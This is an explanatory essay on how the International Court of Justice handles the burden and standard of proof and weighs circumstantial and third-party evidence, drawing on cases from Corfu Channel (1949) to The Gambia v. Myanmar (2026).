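# Standards of proof and circumstantial evidence at the International Court of Justice

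## How the Court finds facts and who must prove them

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal judicial organ of the United Nations, sits at The Hague and decides legal disputes between states. Some disputes are only about the law, but when the states disagree about what happened, the judges must settle the facts before applying it. The standard of proof is how certain they must be of those facts. Circumstantial evidence is indirect evidence from which they may draw conclusions when nobody can produce an eyewitness or a written order. Deciding how much certainty to require and what to infer is hardest when the accused state controls the place where the events happened and the files that record them.

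The Court works under a treaty, the *Statute of the International Court of Justice*. The General Assembly and the Security Council elect its fifteen judges for nine-year terms, and no two may come from the same country. A state with no judge of its own nationality on the bench may choose a judge to sit for the case. Only states may be parties, so individuals can neither sue nor be tried there. The Court has jurisdiction only where both states have consented, whether by referring a particular dispute to it, by joining a treaty that sends disputes there, or by filing a general declaration accepting its jurisdiction.

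Consent also limits which facts are worth proving. The genocide cases rest on Article IX of the Genocide Convention, so the Court can rule only on breaches of that Convention, as it noted in *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015). Proof of a war crime would not by itself win such a case. On 19 November 2026, the Court found that Myanmar had committed genocide against its Rohingya minority. This was the first time in its 80 years that the Court had found that a state committed genocide, according to AFP's *Myanmar guilty of genocide against Rohingya, says top UN court* (2026). *The Court Finally Said the Word* (Amos, 2026) reported that the vote was nine to six.

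### A court without investigators

The Court has no police force or prosecutor, and it cannot subpoena witnesses (order them to testify under threat of punishment). To obtain evidence from a particular place, it must apply under Article 44 of the Statute to the government of that territory, which may be the government accused in the case.

The facts come mostly from the parties. Under the Rules of Court, which the ICJ writes itself, the applicant (the state that brings the case) files a Memorial with its account of the facts and copies of its documents. The respondent (the state on the other side) answers with a Counter-Memorial, which must admit or deny those facts. Once the written stage closes, neither side may add a document unless the other consents or the judges think the document necessary. At the hearing, each side may call witnesses and experts, and both counsel and judges may question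 them. Live testimony can be sparse. The dispute between The Gambia and Myanmar concerned events in at least dozens of villages. At the January 2026 hearings, The Gambia called three witnesses and one expert, and Myanmar called one witness, according to the case page of the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a United Nations body that collects evidence for courts.

The judges do have some powers of their own. The Statute's main provisions on evidence fill five short articles:

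- Article 48: the Court makes orders for the conduct of the case and arranges the taking of evidence.
- Article 49: even before the hearing, the Court may call on the parties' agents (their official representatives) to produce any document or supply any explanation, and it takes formal note of a refusal.
- Article 50: the Court may entrust any person or organization it selects with an enquiry or an expert opinion.
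- Article 51: witnesses and experts answer relevant questions at the hearing, under conditions that the Court lays down in its Rules.
- Article 52: after the time for evidence has passed, the Court may refuse anything further from one side unless the other side consents.

Article 62 of the Rules is a little broader. It allows the Court to call at any time for whatever evidence or explanations it considers necessary, to seek other information itself, and to arrange for a witness or expert to attend. Under neighbouring rules, the judges can gather evidence at the place in question and must let both parties comment on any expert report they commission. These powers are wide on paper, but most of them only allow the Court to request evidence.

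These provisions are also entirely about procedure. They cover who may put what before the judges, when, and in what form, but not how convincing the evidence has to be. The nearest thing to a standard is in Article 53, which requires the judges, when a party fails to appear, to satisfy themselves that the claim is "well founded in fact and law", but the drafters left open how well founded it must be.

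Farnelli (2022), in *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof*, found no standard in the Court's Practice Directions either. National legal systems differ too much to supply one through the "general principles of law" that Article 38 lists among the sources the Court applies. An English judge asks whether a fact is more probable than not in a civil claim, but requires something close to certainty in a criminal trial. In France, Germany or Italy, the judge must be convinced in both kinds of case, although statutes may oblige the judge to credit certain kinds of proof until the other side rebuts them. Farnelli concludes that choosing the standard is a power inherent in judging, because anyone who weighs evidence has to decide at some point that there is enough of it.

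That account of where the power comes from seems right, but it gives little help to a government deciding whether its evidence is sufficient. Members of the Court have complained about this. Judge Rosalyn Higgins wrote in 2003 that the Court should make clear which standards of proof it requires for which kinds of facts.

### Burden, standard and inference

The *burden of proof* determines which party loses if a fact remains unproved. The *standard of proof*, or threshold, is how certain the judges must be before they treat a fact as proved. *Circumstantial* (or indirect) *evidence* is evidence of other facts, from which the judges infer the disputed one. An *inference* is the step of reasoning from proved facts to a fact that nobody proved directly.

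Even experienced counsel can confuse the burden of proof with the standard of proof. Christopher Staker, who led Myanmar's legal team, told the judges in January 2026 that "a significantly higher burden of proof" applied to genocide (Staker, 2026, *First Speech of Mr Christopher Staker*). He meant the standard, which he named correctly a few lines later. The distinction matters because a court may demand more certainty without changing which party must provide it.

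In a hypothetical case, State A accuses State B of sending soldiers across the border to burn down a customs post. Nobody saw the fire start. A produces a satellite image of three trucks leaving B's barracks at dusk, testimony from a herdsman who saw army trucks on the road to the post an hour before the fire, and boot prints that match B's army-issue boots. All of this evidence is circumstantial. B answers that smugglers had threatened the post the week before, and that anyone can buy army boots in the local market. If the judges think soldiers are the more likely culprits but smugglers remain a serious possibility, whether A has proved its case depends on the standard of proof.

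| Standard | What the judges must be able to say | The customs post |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | There is a sound basis for thinking that B's soldiers did it | Passes |
| Balance of probabilities | It is more likely than not that they did it | Passes |
| Clear and convincing evidence | It is highly probable that they did it | Fails |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains that they did it | Fails |

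If A also produced an intercepted radio message in which one of B's officers reports that the post is on fire, its evidence might be clear and convincing. It would probably still not prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, since the officer could have been describing a fire he had only seen from across the border.

The standard of proof varies with the type of proceeding. Many United Nations fact-finding bodies require reasonable grounds to believe. Ordinary civil claims in England and Wales require proof on the balance of probabilities, and certain cases in the United States require clear and convincing evidence. Criminal trials require proof beyond reasonable doubt. For the gravest charges, the ICJ requires "fully conclusive" evidence. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic regards this standard as indistinguishable in practice from the criminal one in *Did the Court Change its Approach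 to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

Ranking the standards of proof is a convenient simplification, and scholars disagree on how many there are. Farnelli finds three in the literature on the Court and suggests that wordings such as "proof in a convincing manner" may be variants of those three. The standards do not correspond to percentages. Probability here means the strength of a belief or how well the evidence justifies it, and judges do not calculate it.

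When the evidence is evenly balanced, the burden of proof decides the case. If the judges in the customs case thought soldiers and smugglers equally likely to be responsible, A would lose on the balance of probabilities, because A made the accusation. Under a higher standard, the burden decides far more cases than exact ties, because the judges may think the applicant's account is quite likely true and still have to reject the claim.

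### The party that asserts a fact must prove it

As a general rule, the party that alleges a fact in support of a claim must prove it (*onus probandi incumbit actori*). The same rule applies to a respondent that brings a counter-claim.

The leading exception comes from *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010), a case about one man's detention. Diallo was a Guinean businessman in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). In October 1995 the prime minister signed a decree expelling him. The authorities arrested him on 5 November, released him on 10 January 1996, and put him on a flight to Abidjan on 31 January. Guinea sued on his behalf. Both governments accepted those dates but disagreed about how long he had been detained. Guinea said that he had been held continuously for 66 days up to 10 January. The DRC said that it had released him after two days, arrested him again no earlier than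 2 January, and held him that second time for at most eight days.

The judges said that the general rule was not absolute and that who must prove a fact depends on the type of fact. Guinea complained partly that officials had denied Diallo procedural guarantees he was entitled to. This is a *negative fact*, a claim that something did not happen. A prisoner can hardly produce a document showing that nobody informed him of his rights, but an authority that followed the procedure can usually produce the paperwork. So the Court would not generally require the applicant to prove the negative.

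The judges immediately qualified this, noting that a state's failure to prove it performed a procedural duty does not always mean it neglected the duty. Some duties do not normally produce written records, and records disappear with time. The Court concluded that, for facts of this kind, "neither party is alone in bearing the burden of proof".

The file contained a committal note dated 5 November and a release document dated 10 January, but nothing from the DRC about a release and a second arrest in between. The judges found it "hardly comprehensible" that a state could have no administrative trace of such events if they had occurred. The DRC pointed to a letter of 30 November in which Diallo wrote to the prime minister and the finance minister about debts owed to his companies, without mentioning that he was in prison. The judges did not find this persuasive, because Diallo had been able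 to correspond with the outside world while in custody. They found that he had been detained for the whole 66 days.

This finding may not have needed the exception. The release and the second arrest were positive facts asserted by the DRC, so the ordinary rule already required the DRC to prove them. The passage on negative facts adds the idea that a state's lack of records can have evidential weight where a state would normally have them.

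The Court was not generally lenient with Guinea either. Guinea alleged that Diallo was arrested again on 14 January and detained for 17 more days, but it had no evidence for this and had given the date as 17 January in its written pleadings. The Court accepted detention only from 25 January, because the DRC admitted that much. It also rejected, for lack of evidence, the allegation that guards had threatened to kill Diallo. The judges still held unanimously that the expulsion had violated international law (ICJ, 2010). When the Court later set the damages, in the ICJ's *Compensation owed by the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, it kept the general rule but said it would apply the rule flexibly, since the respondent might be better placed to establish certain facts.

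In 2015, the Court kept the exception for negative facts narrow in a case Croatia had brought against Serbia, alleging genocide in attacks on Croat towns and villages that began in 1991. Croatia accepted that an applicant generally has to prove its case. But it argued that the Court should draw conclusions against Serbia, because Serbia had exercised exclusive control over the territory, was best placed to explain what had happened there, and had offered no adequate explanation. Serbia replied that this would reverse the burden of proof.

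The ICJ sided with Serbia in paragraphs 170 to 176 of the judgment. It repeated the Diallo exception but declined to apply it, because neither the subject-matter nor the nature of the dispute made it appropriate to reverse the burden of proof. Serbia did not have to prove that no genocidal acts had taken place in the localities Croatia named, and the Court could not require Serbia to explain the facts Croatia alleged. Serbia did have a duty to co-operate by providing any evidence it held that could help the judges, a duty the Court had stated in 2010 in the Pulp Mills case between Argentina and Uruguay. The judges recalled that Serbia had handed over about 200 documents at Croatia's request. They applied the same principles to Serbia's counter-claim about Croatia's 1995 offensive.

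The two decisions can be reconciled because in both, the Court declined to make a party prove that something had not happened. In Diallo, this helped the applicant, whose complaint was about an omission. In Croatia's case, it helped the respondent, because the applicant alleged killings, which are positive events that an accuser can in principle prove. Control of the territory and the archives therefore does not, on its own, shift the burden of proof. This disadvantages applicants whose opponents hold most of the evidence.

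### When the respondent has to answer anyway

The Gambia brought its case in 2019 over military operations in Myanmar's Rakhine State in 2016 and 2017. It relied heavily on the reports of a United Nations Fact-Finding Mission, which drew on interviews with hundreds of unnamed people. On 16 January 2026 Ko Ko Hlaing, Myanmar's agent, told the judges that The Gambia had "failed to meet its burden of proof", according to Reuters' *Myanmar tells World Court Gambia has not proven Rohingya genocide case*. This is a conventional defence, since the applicant must prove its case.

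Staker went further the same day and accused The Gambia of trying to shift the burden of proof. He argued that neither Myanmar nor the Court could question anonymous witnesses, and that if the judges accepted the Mission's findings, Myanmar would in effect have to disprove them. He added that The Gambia had received some 42 witness statements from the IIMM but put only 12 into evidence. He also quoted the Court's statement in Croatia's case that it could not demand explanations from a respondent.

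Myanmar made the same argument about intent. To win, The Gambia had to show that an intent to destroy the Rohingya was the only reasonable inference from the army's conduct. The Gambia said that Myanmar had failed to establish any other reasonable inference. Myanmar answered that it did not have to establish anything. It also said that The Gambia's list of "indicators" of genocidal intent, such as extreme brutality and sexual violence, amounted to a presumption of guilt.

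Just Security's *Proving Genocide* (2026), a commentary published during the hearings, rejects all of this by distinguishing two burdens. The *legal burden* stays on the applicant throughout. The Court would have had to dismiss the claim if The Gambia had offered no evidence, but if Myanmar had offered none, the Court would not have had to accept the claim and would still have asked whether The Gambia's evidence met the standard. The *tactical burden*, as some scholars call it, is the practical pressure on a respondent once the evidence against it is strong enough to persuade the judges if unanswered. The respondent can attack that evidence, bring its own, offer another explanation of the same facts, or stay silent and accept a higher risk of losing.

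In the customs post case, B never has to prove that smugglers lit the fire. But if B doesn't mention smugglers, the judges may not think of them, and the trucks and boot prints will look more conclusive. A would then be closer to meeting its burden of proof, although the burden itself would not have changed.

The ICJ cannot be treating a respondent's silence as conclusive in genocide cases. Its requirement that the judges be fully convinced would mean little if an opponent's silence could satisfy it, and Croatia had complained of such silence without getting the burden reversed. Under an older and harsher view, a respondent who does not answer a plausible first showing automatically loses the point. Farnelli cites a claims commission between the United States and Mexico, which held in 1926 that evidence from one party which the other does not rebut "must necessarily be considered as conclusive".

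Just Security has the stronger legal argument. Evidence that supports an inference is not a presumption, and strong evidence against a respondent does not give it a legal duty to disprove the claim. Staker's complaint about anonymous witnesses still has some merit. The distinction between legal and tactical burdens is fair only if the respondent has a real chance to answer, and an anonymous witness's account is hard to challenge. That is a reason for the judges to give the account less weight, but it does not change who must prove the claim. Myanmar could also have contradicted the Mission's findings with evidence about its own army's operations, if it had such evidence.

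The layout of the judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) fits this reading. The sections on the burden and standard of proof are one paragraph each. The Court devoted 49 paragraphs to how much weight to give the various kinds of evidence, and another 25 to whether some other inference could explain what Myanmar's forces had done.

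## How the Court weighs different kinds of evidence

Lawyers distinguish *admissibility*, whether a court will consider an item of evidence, from *weight*, how much the item counts once it is considered. In an English or American criminal trial, the jury may never hear a second-hand account because the judge has ruled it inadmissible. The ICJ has hardly any rules on admissibility. A state that files on time can submit almost anything, including newspaper cuttings, sketch-maps, videos and a rebel leader's book, and the judges then decide how much weight to give it.

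A government preparing a case has to work out from earlier judgments which evidence the Court tends to trust. The Court explained this most fully in a case about a war in central Africa.

### The criteria in Armed Activities

The DRC sued Uganda in 1999 for invading its territory the year before and for supporting rebels there. In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, the ICJ (2005) had to assess Security Council resolutions, reports by United Nations officials, government white papers, books and press articles. The judges said they would decide which items were relevant and which had *probative value* (power to prove the alleged fact), and would explain what they had set aside. They said they would find only the facts they needed to rule on the claims, rather than attempt a general account of five years of war.

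They then listed what would affect the weight of an item. They would be cautious about:

- material that somebody had prepared specially for the case;
- material from a single source.

They would prefer, or give particular attention to:

- evidence from the time of the events, from people with direct knowledge of them;
- reliable evidence in which people acknowledge facts that are unfavourable to their own state;
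- evidence whose accuracy no impartial person had challenged, even before the litigation began;
- evidence from people directly involved, whom experienced judges had then cross-examined (questioned in order to test their accounts).

Most of these criteria are ways of judging whether a person was in a position to know the fact, and whether that person had a reason to assert it even if it was false.

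The Court had the report of Uganda's Porter Commission in mind when it set the criterion about cross-examination. Uganda had set up this judicial inquiry to investigate allegations that its army was plundering Congolese resources. The Commission heard Ugandan officers under oath, and its judges cross-examined them. Both governments accepted the report, and nobody had challenged its credibility since publication. It was among the strongest evidence a government can provide, because the witnesses knew the facts and often had good reason to keep quiet about them.

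The Court applied the criteria to two sets of events in August 1998, with opposite results. The DRC alleged that on 4 August, Ugandan and Rwandan troops boarded airliners at Goma, in the east of the country, and flew to a military base at Kitona, near the Atlantic coast and about 1,800 km from Uganda. They allegedly planned to march from there on the capital and overthrow President Laurent-Désiré Kabila. Uganda denied that any of its soldiers had taken part. When the judges examined the DRC's evidence item by item, it proved less substantial than it had looked.

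| The DRC's evidence | The Court's difficulty with it |
|---|---|
| Testimony from captured Ugandan soldiers, mentioned in the Memorial | The DRC never produced it |
| An interview with an airline pilot who said there had been Ugandans at a hotel | An official of the Congolese "Service for the Military Detection of Unpatriotic Activities" conducted it more than three years after the events, when the case was already under way, and the text had no signature |
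| A statement from October 1998 by another pilot, who said that Ugandan officers had told him of a plan to topple Kabila within ten days | It was closer to the events, but nothing showed how or in what circumstances he had given it |
| A video of a man who was supposedly a Ugandan prisoner of war | It came with no translation and no information about its source |
| Press articles | Some relied on a single news agency report or an interested source, and others named no source |
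| A captured T-55 tank, supposedly Ugandan | The DRC and Rwanda used the same type |

The DRC's own documents further weakened its claim that Uganda took part in the Kitona operation. The white paper attached to its application attributed the operation to between 600 and 800 Rwandan soldiers. Its ambassador wrote to the Security Council in September 1998 about 800 soldiers from Rwanda. At a press conference nine days after the attack, he mentioned only Rwandans at Kitona and said the Ugandans were on the other side of the country, advancing on Bunia. The Court concluded that Uganda's participation had "not been established to its satisfaction".

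In the east, the parties disagreed much less about the facts, and the evidence was better. Brigadier General Kazini, who had commanded the Ugandan forces in the DRC, had told the Porter Commission about "the capture of Beni, that was on 7 August 1998". The Court adopted his date instead of the DRC's date of 6 August, and noted that most other evidence about events in this period was indirect and less reliable than sworn statements to the Commission.

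Criteria like these leave the judges much discretion. James Kateka, the judge Uganda chose for the case, complained in *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka* of a "tendency to discount evidence in favour of Uganda". One of his examples was a report on the recruitment of thousands of Rwandan Hutu fighters into Kabila's army, which the majority had dismissed as irrelevant. A judge appointed by the losing side might be expected to say this, but the Court did not rank its criteria or say what happens when they conflict, so a losing party can nearly always find an item that deserved more weight.

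### Admissions and press reports

The Court took its approach to admissions from *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). Nicaragua had accused the United States of arming the contra rebels and mining its harbours. The United States withdrew after losing on jurisdiction and called no witnesses, but its officials had talked about the operations in public. The Court held that statements by high-ranking political figures are "of particular probative value" when they acknowledge facts unfavourable to their own state. It added that an official transcript carries more weight than a newspaper's version of the same remarks.

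Conversely, the Court treats a minister's testimony in favour of his own government "with great reserve", because he "will probably tend to identify himself with the interests of his country". In 2005, it extended both halves of the rule to senior military officers. Uganda had submitted a sworn statement from its army's chief of staff, prepared with the case in view, that the DRC held no Ugandan prisoners of war. The judges gave this statement little credit because it helped Uganda, but they relied on General Kazini, from the same army, whose account was against Uganda's interests.

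Press reports have a lower status. In the 1980 case about the American hostages in Tehran, the Court accepted that press information can be useful when it is "wholly consistent and concordant as to the main facts". The Court was stricter in its Nicaragua judgment. It treated press reports as unable to prove a fact by themselves, though they could corroborate other evidence, and warned that many reports of an event may all come from one source, in which case they are worth no more than that source. The articles about Kitona were also inconsistent. One writer reported 150 Ugandan troops there under a Rwandan colonel, while another described rebels fleeing a Ugandan battalion of several hundred men.

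Arithmetic shows why the number of independent sources matters, although the judges do not calculate probabilities this way. Suppose a reader initially thinks an event is as likely as not (odds of 1 to 1), and a careful reporter is four times as likely to report it if it happened as if it did not. One report raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Three reports from separate investigations raise them to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98 per cent. But if three newspapers reprinted the same agency dispatch, the probability stays at 80 per cent.

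### Evidence obtained unlawfully

The criteria for judging whether evidence is believable don't cover how a party obtained it. That question arose in the Court's first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949). In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Three weeks later, the Royal Navy swept the Albanian part of the strait against Albania's clearly expressed wishes and cut 22 mines loose.

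Britain argued that it had to secure the mines before anybody could remove them, and that a state may intervene on another's territory to collect evidence for an international court. The judges rejected this argument because they thought a right of intervention would in practice belong only to the most powerful states and could pervert the administration of international justice. They declared that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty, and treated that declaration as sufficient redress.

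In the Corfu Channel case, the Court used the mines that the British navy had swept as part of the proof of what had damaged the ships. It inferred that Albania knew about the mines and ruled against Albania on that part of the case. The Court treated the navy's unlawful search as a separate wrong with its own remedy and did not discard the evidence that came from it.

*Corfu Channel* supports only the conclusion that unlawful collection does not automatically make evidence unusable. The judgment does not discuss whether the illegality should have excluded the mines as evidence. It therefore leaves open how the Court would respond if a respondent objected directly to intercepted calls or stolen files, and whether it would treat a minor trespass differently from a grave violation.

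Other rules may matter more than *Corfu Channel* for some kinds of intelligence. The Convention against Torture bars statements made under torture as evidence in any proceedings, except against the alleged torturer. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes an embassy's archives and official correspondence inviolable, which would give a state a strong argument for excluding cables stolen from its embassy. By contrast, a satellite photographing a site from orbit does not enter anyone's territory.

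In 2014 the Court again dealt with a case involving espionage, but it never had to decide whether it would accept evidence obtained by espionage. Timor-Leste had accused Australia of bugging its cabinet offices during negotiations over oil and gas, and Australian agents had then seized papers from the Canberra office of one of its lawyers. The Court ordered Australia to keep the papers sealed and not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers, which protected Timor-Leste's confidential preparations for litigation. Australia later returned the papers and Timor-Leste dropped the case.

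In practice, weight may be a bigger obstacle than admissibility. Intelligence services dislike revealing how they obtained something, and the Kitona evidence was weakened by similar gaps, because the video had no source and nobody could connect the statements to any known circumstances. A government invites the same response if it submits a transcript of an intercepted call but will not say where or how it made the recording. Lawfully collected evidence can also fail, as the satellite images in *Oil Platforms* (2003) did because they were not clear enough. The mines from the Corfu Channel were easier to assess because they were physical objects that experts could examine.

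### Relying on a criminal tribunal

The ICJ cannot investigate a war by itself, so it is attractive to rely on a body that already has. Bosnia and Herzegovina filed its genocide case against Yugoslavia in March 1993, and the ICJ issued its judgment, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), in February 2007. During those fourteen years, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the Security Council created to try individuals, heard thousands of witnesses and convicted officers for the massacre at Srebrenica.

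The Court reasoned that the tribunal's work met the Court's 2005 criteria, because the tribunal had heard people directly involved and lawyers had cross-examined them. The Court would in principle accept the tribunal's findings of fact at trial as "highly persuasive", unless an appeal had overturned them. The tribunal's conclusions from those facts, including conclusions about intent, also deserved due weight.

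The Court distinguished these findings from the tribunal's other output. It gave no weight as evidence to charges in an indictment, since they were only the prosecutor's allegations. It also gave no weight to a judge's confirmation of an indictment or to a ruling halfway through a trial that the case should continue, because at those stages the tribunal decides only whether the evidence could support a conviction. Guilty pleas, with their agreed statements of facts, could carry some weight.

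The reservation about appeals mattered in 2015, when the Court considered Serbia's counter-claim against Croatia. Serbia relied on a trial judgment that Croatian forces had unlawfully shelled civilian areas of the town of Knin. The tribunal's appeals chamber had rejected the method behind that finding by three votes to two. Despite the narrow majority, the ICJ gave greater weight to the appeal judgment. It did not want to act as a further court of appeal from the tribunal.

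### United Nations investigators and the lower standard

There was no comparable body of judgments on the Rohingya. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026), published six months before the judgment, described earlier criminal findings as a "stabilising crutch" that had made Srebrenica manageable. The Gambia, a West African state, had no investigators in Myanmar and depended on evidence others had collected, as states usually do when they sue in the common interest rather than over an injury to themselves. Michael Becker, a lawyer at Trinity College Dublin, links the Court's growing exposure to third-party evidence partly to the rise of such cases.

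The Gambia's main source was the United Nations Fact-Finding Mission, which used the standard of reasonable grounds to believe, whereas the Court would require fully conclusive evidence. In January 2026, Staker, one of Myanmar's lawyers, argued that neither the Mission's reports nor the statements it had collected met the standard the Court should require, according to CNI News' *Myanmar argues Gambia's statements do not meet evidentiary standards* (2026). Myanmar's lawyers also called the Mission biased, van den Berg reported for Reuters.

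The objection about the standard is strong. In the Bosnian case, the Court had itself refused to give weight to decisions that the Yugoslavia tribunal made on a low standard of proof. If a judge's confirmation of an indictment carries no weight, it is fair to ask why a finding by a panel of investigators, with no defence lawyers present, should carry any.

The best reply is that a standard of proof applies to a conclusion, not to every item of evidence behind it. A later court learns little from a confirmed indictment beyond the fact that a judge thought there was a case to answer. A fact-finding report can set out what witnesses described, where and when it happened, how the investigators checked it and which other sources agree. The ICJ can set aside the investigators' conclusion and still use that material. "Reasonable grounds" is also only the minimum the investigators needed before making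 a finding, so a finding made on that standard may rest on overwhelming evidence.

In the example of the burnt customs post, suppose that a United Nations inquiry interviewed the herdsman, studied the satellite image and found reasonable grounds to believe that B's soldiers were responsible. The Court could not treat the case as fully proved on the basis of that finding alone. It could ask how the inquiry had tested the herdsman's story, then add the intercepted radio message and perhaps the testimony of a deserter from B's army. Together, this evidence might rule out the smugglers, which the inquiry's report alone would not. But if A also called the herdsman as a witness, the Court would have to treat him and the report as largely the same source.

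According to Milanovic's account in EJIL: Talk!, the Court answered Myanmar that the Mission's lower standard called for some caution in relying on its reports. But the judges found the Mission's methodology rigorous and considered the reports more credible on the whole than similar sources they had used before. Milanovic did not think this "terribly novel".

The Court could also turn to the IIMM, which collects evidence for criminal trials and so works to the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. It had given both parties material including nine analytical reports and 40 witness statements. Some of this was relevant to Myanmar's defence, such as a report on the weapons of the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), the armed group Myanmar said it had been fighting. According to the IIMM, the judges gave considerable weight to the witness statements and six analytical reports because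 of the demanding methodology behind them.

This material has limits too. Collecting evidence to a criminal standard does not test it the way a criminal trial does, where the defence can cross-examine. The IIMM shared only a small selection of its evidence, with redactions to protect witnesses. It describes the selection as representative, but the parties could not check this against the whole collection. The two bodies were also not fully independent sources, since the Mission handed its files to the IIMM when the Mission closed in 2019. Their agreement adds little where both relied on the same interview.

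These weaknesses are less serious because the Court examined the evidence itself rather than simply adopting the investigators' conclusions. It went place by place, spending 39 paragraphs on events in three villages and 23 on seven other locations, before it turned to what the operations had in common. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the judgment, reports that the Court accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths. But the Court found that one of the four kinds of genocidal act that The Gambia alleged, imposing measures intended to prevent births among the Rohingya, had not been conclusively proved.

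## Inferring a state's knowledge from its control of territory

Investigators can document harm through interviews and photographs, but they can rarely show what a government knew, because the best evidence of that is in its files and its officials' memories. The Court faced this problem in its first case, *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), and its reasoning there remains the starting point for proving a state's knowledge indirectly.

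### The explosions

On 22 October 1946 the British cruisers *Mauritius* and *Leander* and the destroyers *Saumarez* and *Volage* sailed north from Corfu through Albanian waters. In May, an Albanian battery had fired at two other British cruisers in the same strait, and Albania was demanding that foreign ships ask permission before passing. Britain sent the squadron partly to test whether Albania had changed its attitude. Shortly before 3 p.m., *Saumarez* hit a mine outside the Bay of Saranda. *Volage* hit another mine while towing her but still brought her back to Corfu. The explosions killed 44 men and injured 42.

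The mines that British minesweepers found there three weeks later were German GY mines, which float below the surface on a cable and explode on contact. By the time of the hearing, Albania accepted that the mines had been laid recently but suggested that this happened after 22 October, which would mean the destroyers had hit something else. The Court's three naval experts, from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, could not settle the point by examining the mines, because their condition would hardly have changed over a few days.

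The judges settled the question by elimination. The damage could not have come from floating or magnetic mines, and it matched moored mines with a charge of about 600 pounds. The British navy had swept the channel in October 1944, found nothing, and checked again in January and February 1945. For Albania's theory to be true, at least two stray mines of the right power must have survived these sweeps, both ships must have hit them close together, and somebody must then have laid a new field in the same place. The Court called this "too improbable to be accepted". *Dissenting opinion by Judge Azevedo* (1949) disagrees with other parts of the judgment but accepts this step, and compares it to John Stuart Mill's rules for isolating a cause.

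The case therefore already relied on circumstantial evidence before the question of blame arose. Identifying what sank into a ship's hull is easier than identifying who put it there, and there was much less evidence on the second question.

### Why the charges of minelaying and collusion failed

Britain argued in the alternative that Albania had laid the mines, had connived with somebody else who laid them, or had at least known about them.

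Britain barely argued that Albania had laid the mines, and produced no evidence that it had. Albania had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats. Bohuslav Ečer, the judge Albania had chosen for the case, wrote in his 1949 dissent that Britain had "virtually abandoned" the charge. The majority did not consider it further.

Britain put most of its effort into the charge of collusion. It alleged that two Yugoslav warships, the *Mljet* and the *Meljine*, had laid the minefield just before 22 October, either at Albania's request or with its acquiescence. Its main witness was Karel Kovacic, a former lieutenant-commander in the Yugoslav navy. He testified that around 18 October he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers at Šibenik, several hundred kilometres up the Adriatic coast, and that the ships then left and returned a few days after the explosions.

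The Court sent two of its experts to Šibenik to check what Kovacic could have seen. They had the *M 2*, a minesweeper of the same class, moored in the cove and went past it in a launch at about the same time relative to sunset. At 520 metres they could make out people on deck, and they concluded that he could have seen men loading mines. He claimed to have seen that the mines were newly painted, but he could not have, because the ships would have been in shadow. Nor could he have seen the ships later from the terrace of a house he had visited. When the *M 2* changed its berth, the experts watching from the terrace saw only the smoke from its funnel.

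Krylov (1949), in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Krylov*, thought that the visit deprived the testimony of any value. That goes too far, since the experts confirmed that the most important sighting was possible. The majority had the better objection that Kovacic's story did not prove the charge even if it was true, so they declined to decide whether he was truthful. He had seen mines on ships at Šibenik, but he had not seen those ships lay mines off Saranda. His source for that was a Yugoslav officer he refused to name, who had heard it from another officer.

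The judges held that such statements were not conclusive evidence, and that a charge of "such exceptional gravity" against a state required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here". They did not define that degree of certainty.

Britain also offered circumstantial evidence of collusion. It said that Yugoslavia was the only neighbouring state with GY mines, and that Yugoslavia and Albania had signed a treaty of friendship and mutual assistance in July 1946. The Court found no legal proof that Yugoslavia had any GY mines, and added that even a treaty creating a close alliance does not show that the allies took part in a crime. *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Winiarski* (1949) rejected the majority's legal basis for holding Albania responsible, but agreed that Britain's indirect evidence did not prove collusion. Albania's counsel suggested that Greece might have laid the mines, but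 conceded that he had no proof. The Court concluded that the minelayers were unknown.

### What control of territory allows a court to infer

That left the claim that Albania must have known, whoever laid the mines. The Court reasoned as follows:

1. The presence of the mines in Albanian waters does not by itself prove that Albania knew of them.
2. Other states may nevertheless ask a state to explain an unlawful act on its territory. It cannot escape by replying that it knows nothing, and may have to say, "up to a certain point", what it did to find out.
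3. Control of territory does not show that a state knew, or ought to have known, of the act or of who committed it. By itself, control neither makes the state responsible at first sight nor shifts the burden of proof.
4. Control does affect the methods of proof. The victim often cannot obtain direct evidence from territory that another state controls exclusively, so it should have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".
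5. Indirect evidence has special weight when it consists of a series of linked facts that lead logically to a single conclusion.
6. The inferences must "leave no room for reasonable doubt".

Points 3 and 4 favour opposite sides, and later litigants have tended to quote whichever helps their case. Point 3 protects a state from liability merely for owning the coast. Without it, a government would have to answer for anything that smugglers or foreign agents did on its soil, including acts it could not have detected. Point 4 protects the victim when a state keeps everyone else out, since that state could otherwise defeat any claim by pointing to the lack of outside witnesses.

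### The evidence that Albania knew

The majority relied on Albania's behaviour before and after the explosions, and on how hard it would have been to lay mines in the Corfu Channel unnoticed. It said these two groups of facts corroborated each other.

Albania had been watching the strait closely since at least May 1946. In diplomatic notes, it insisted that foreign ships obtain permission, and in one it disclosed a "General Order" under which the coastal commander had fired towards the British cruisers. Albanian forces also shot at a United Nations relief tug and its barges a week after the explosions. Captain Ali Shtino, who was standing in for the coastal defence commander just before 22 October, testified that look-outs had orders to report every movement in the channel. Both sides agreed that the minefield was recent, so the minelayers must have worked while this watch was in place. The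 judges thought this alone made Albania's ignorance "somewhat improbable".

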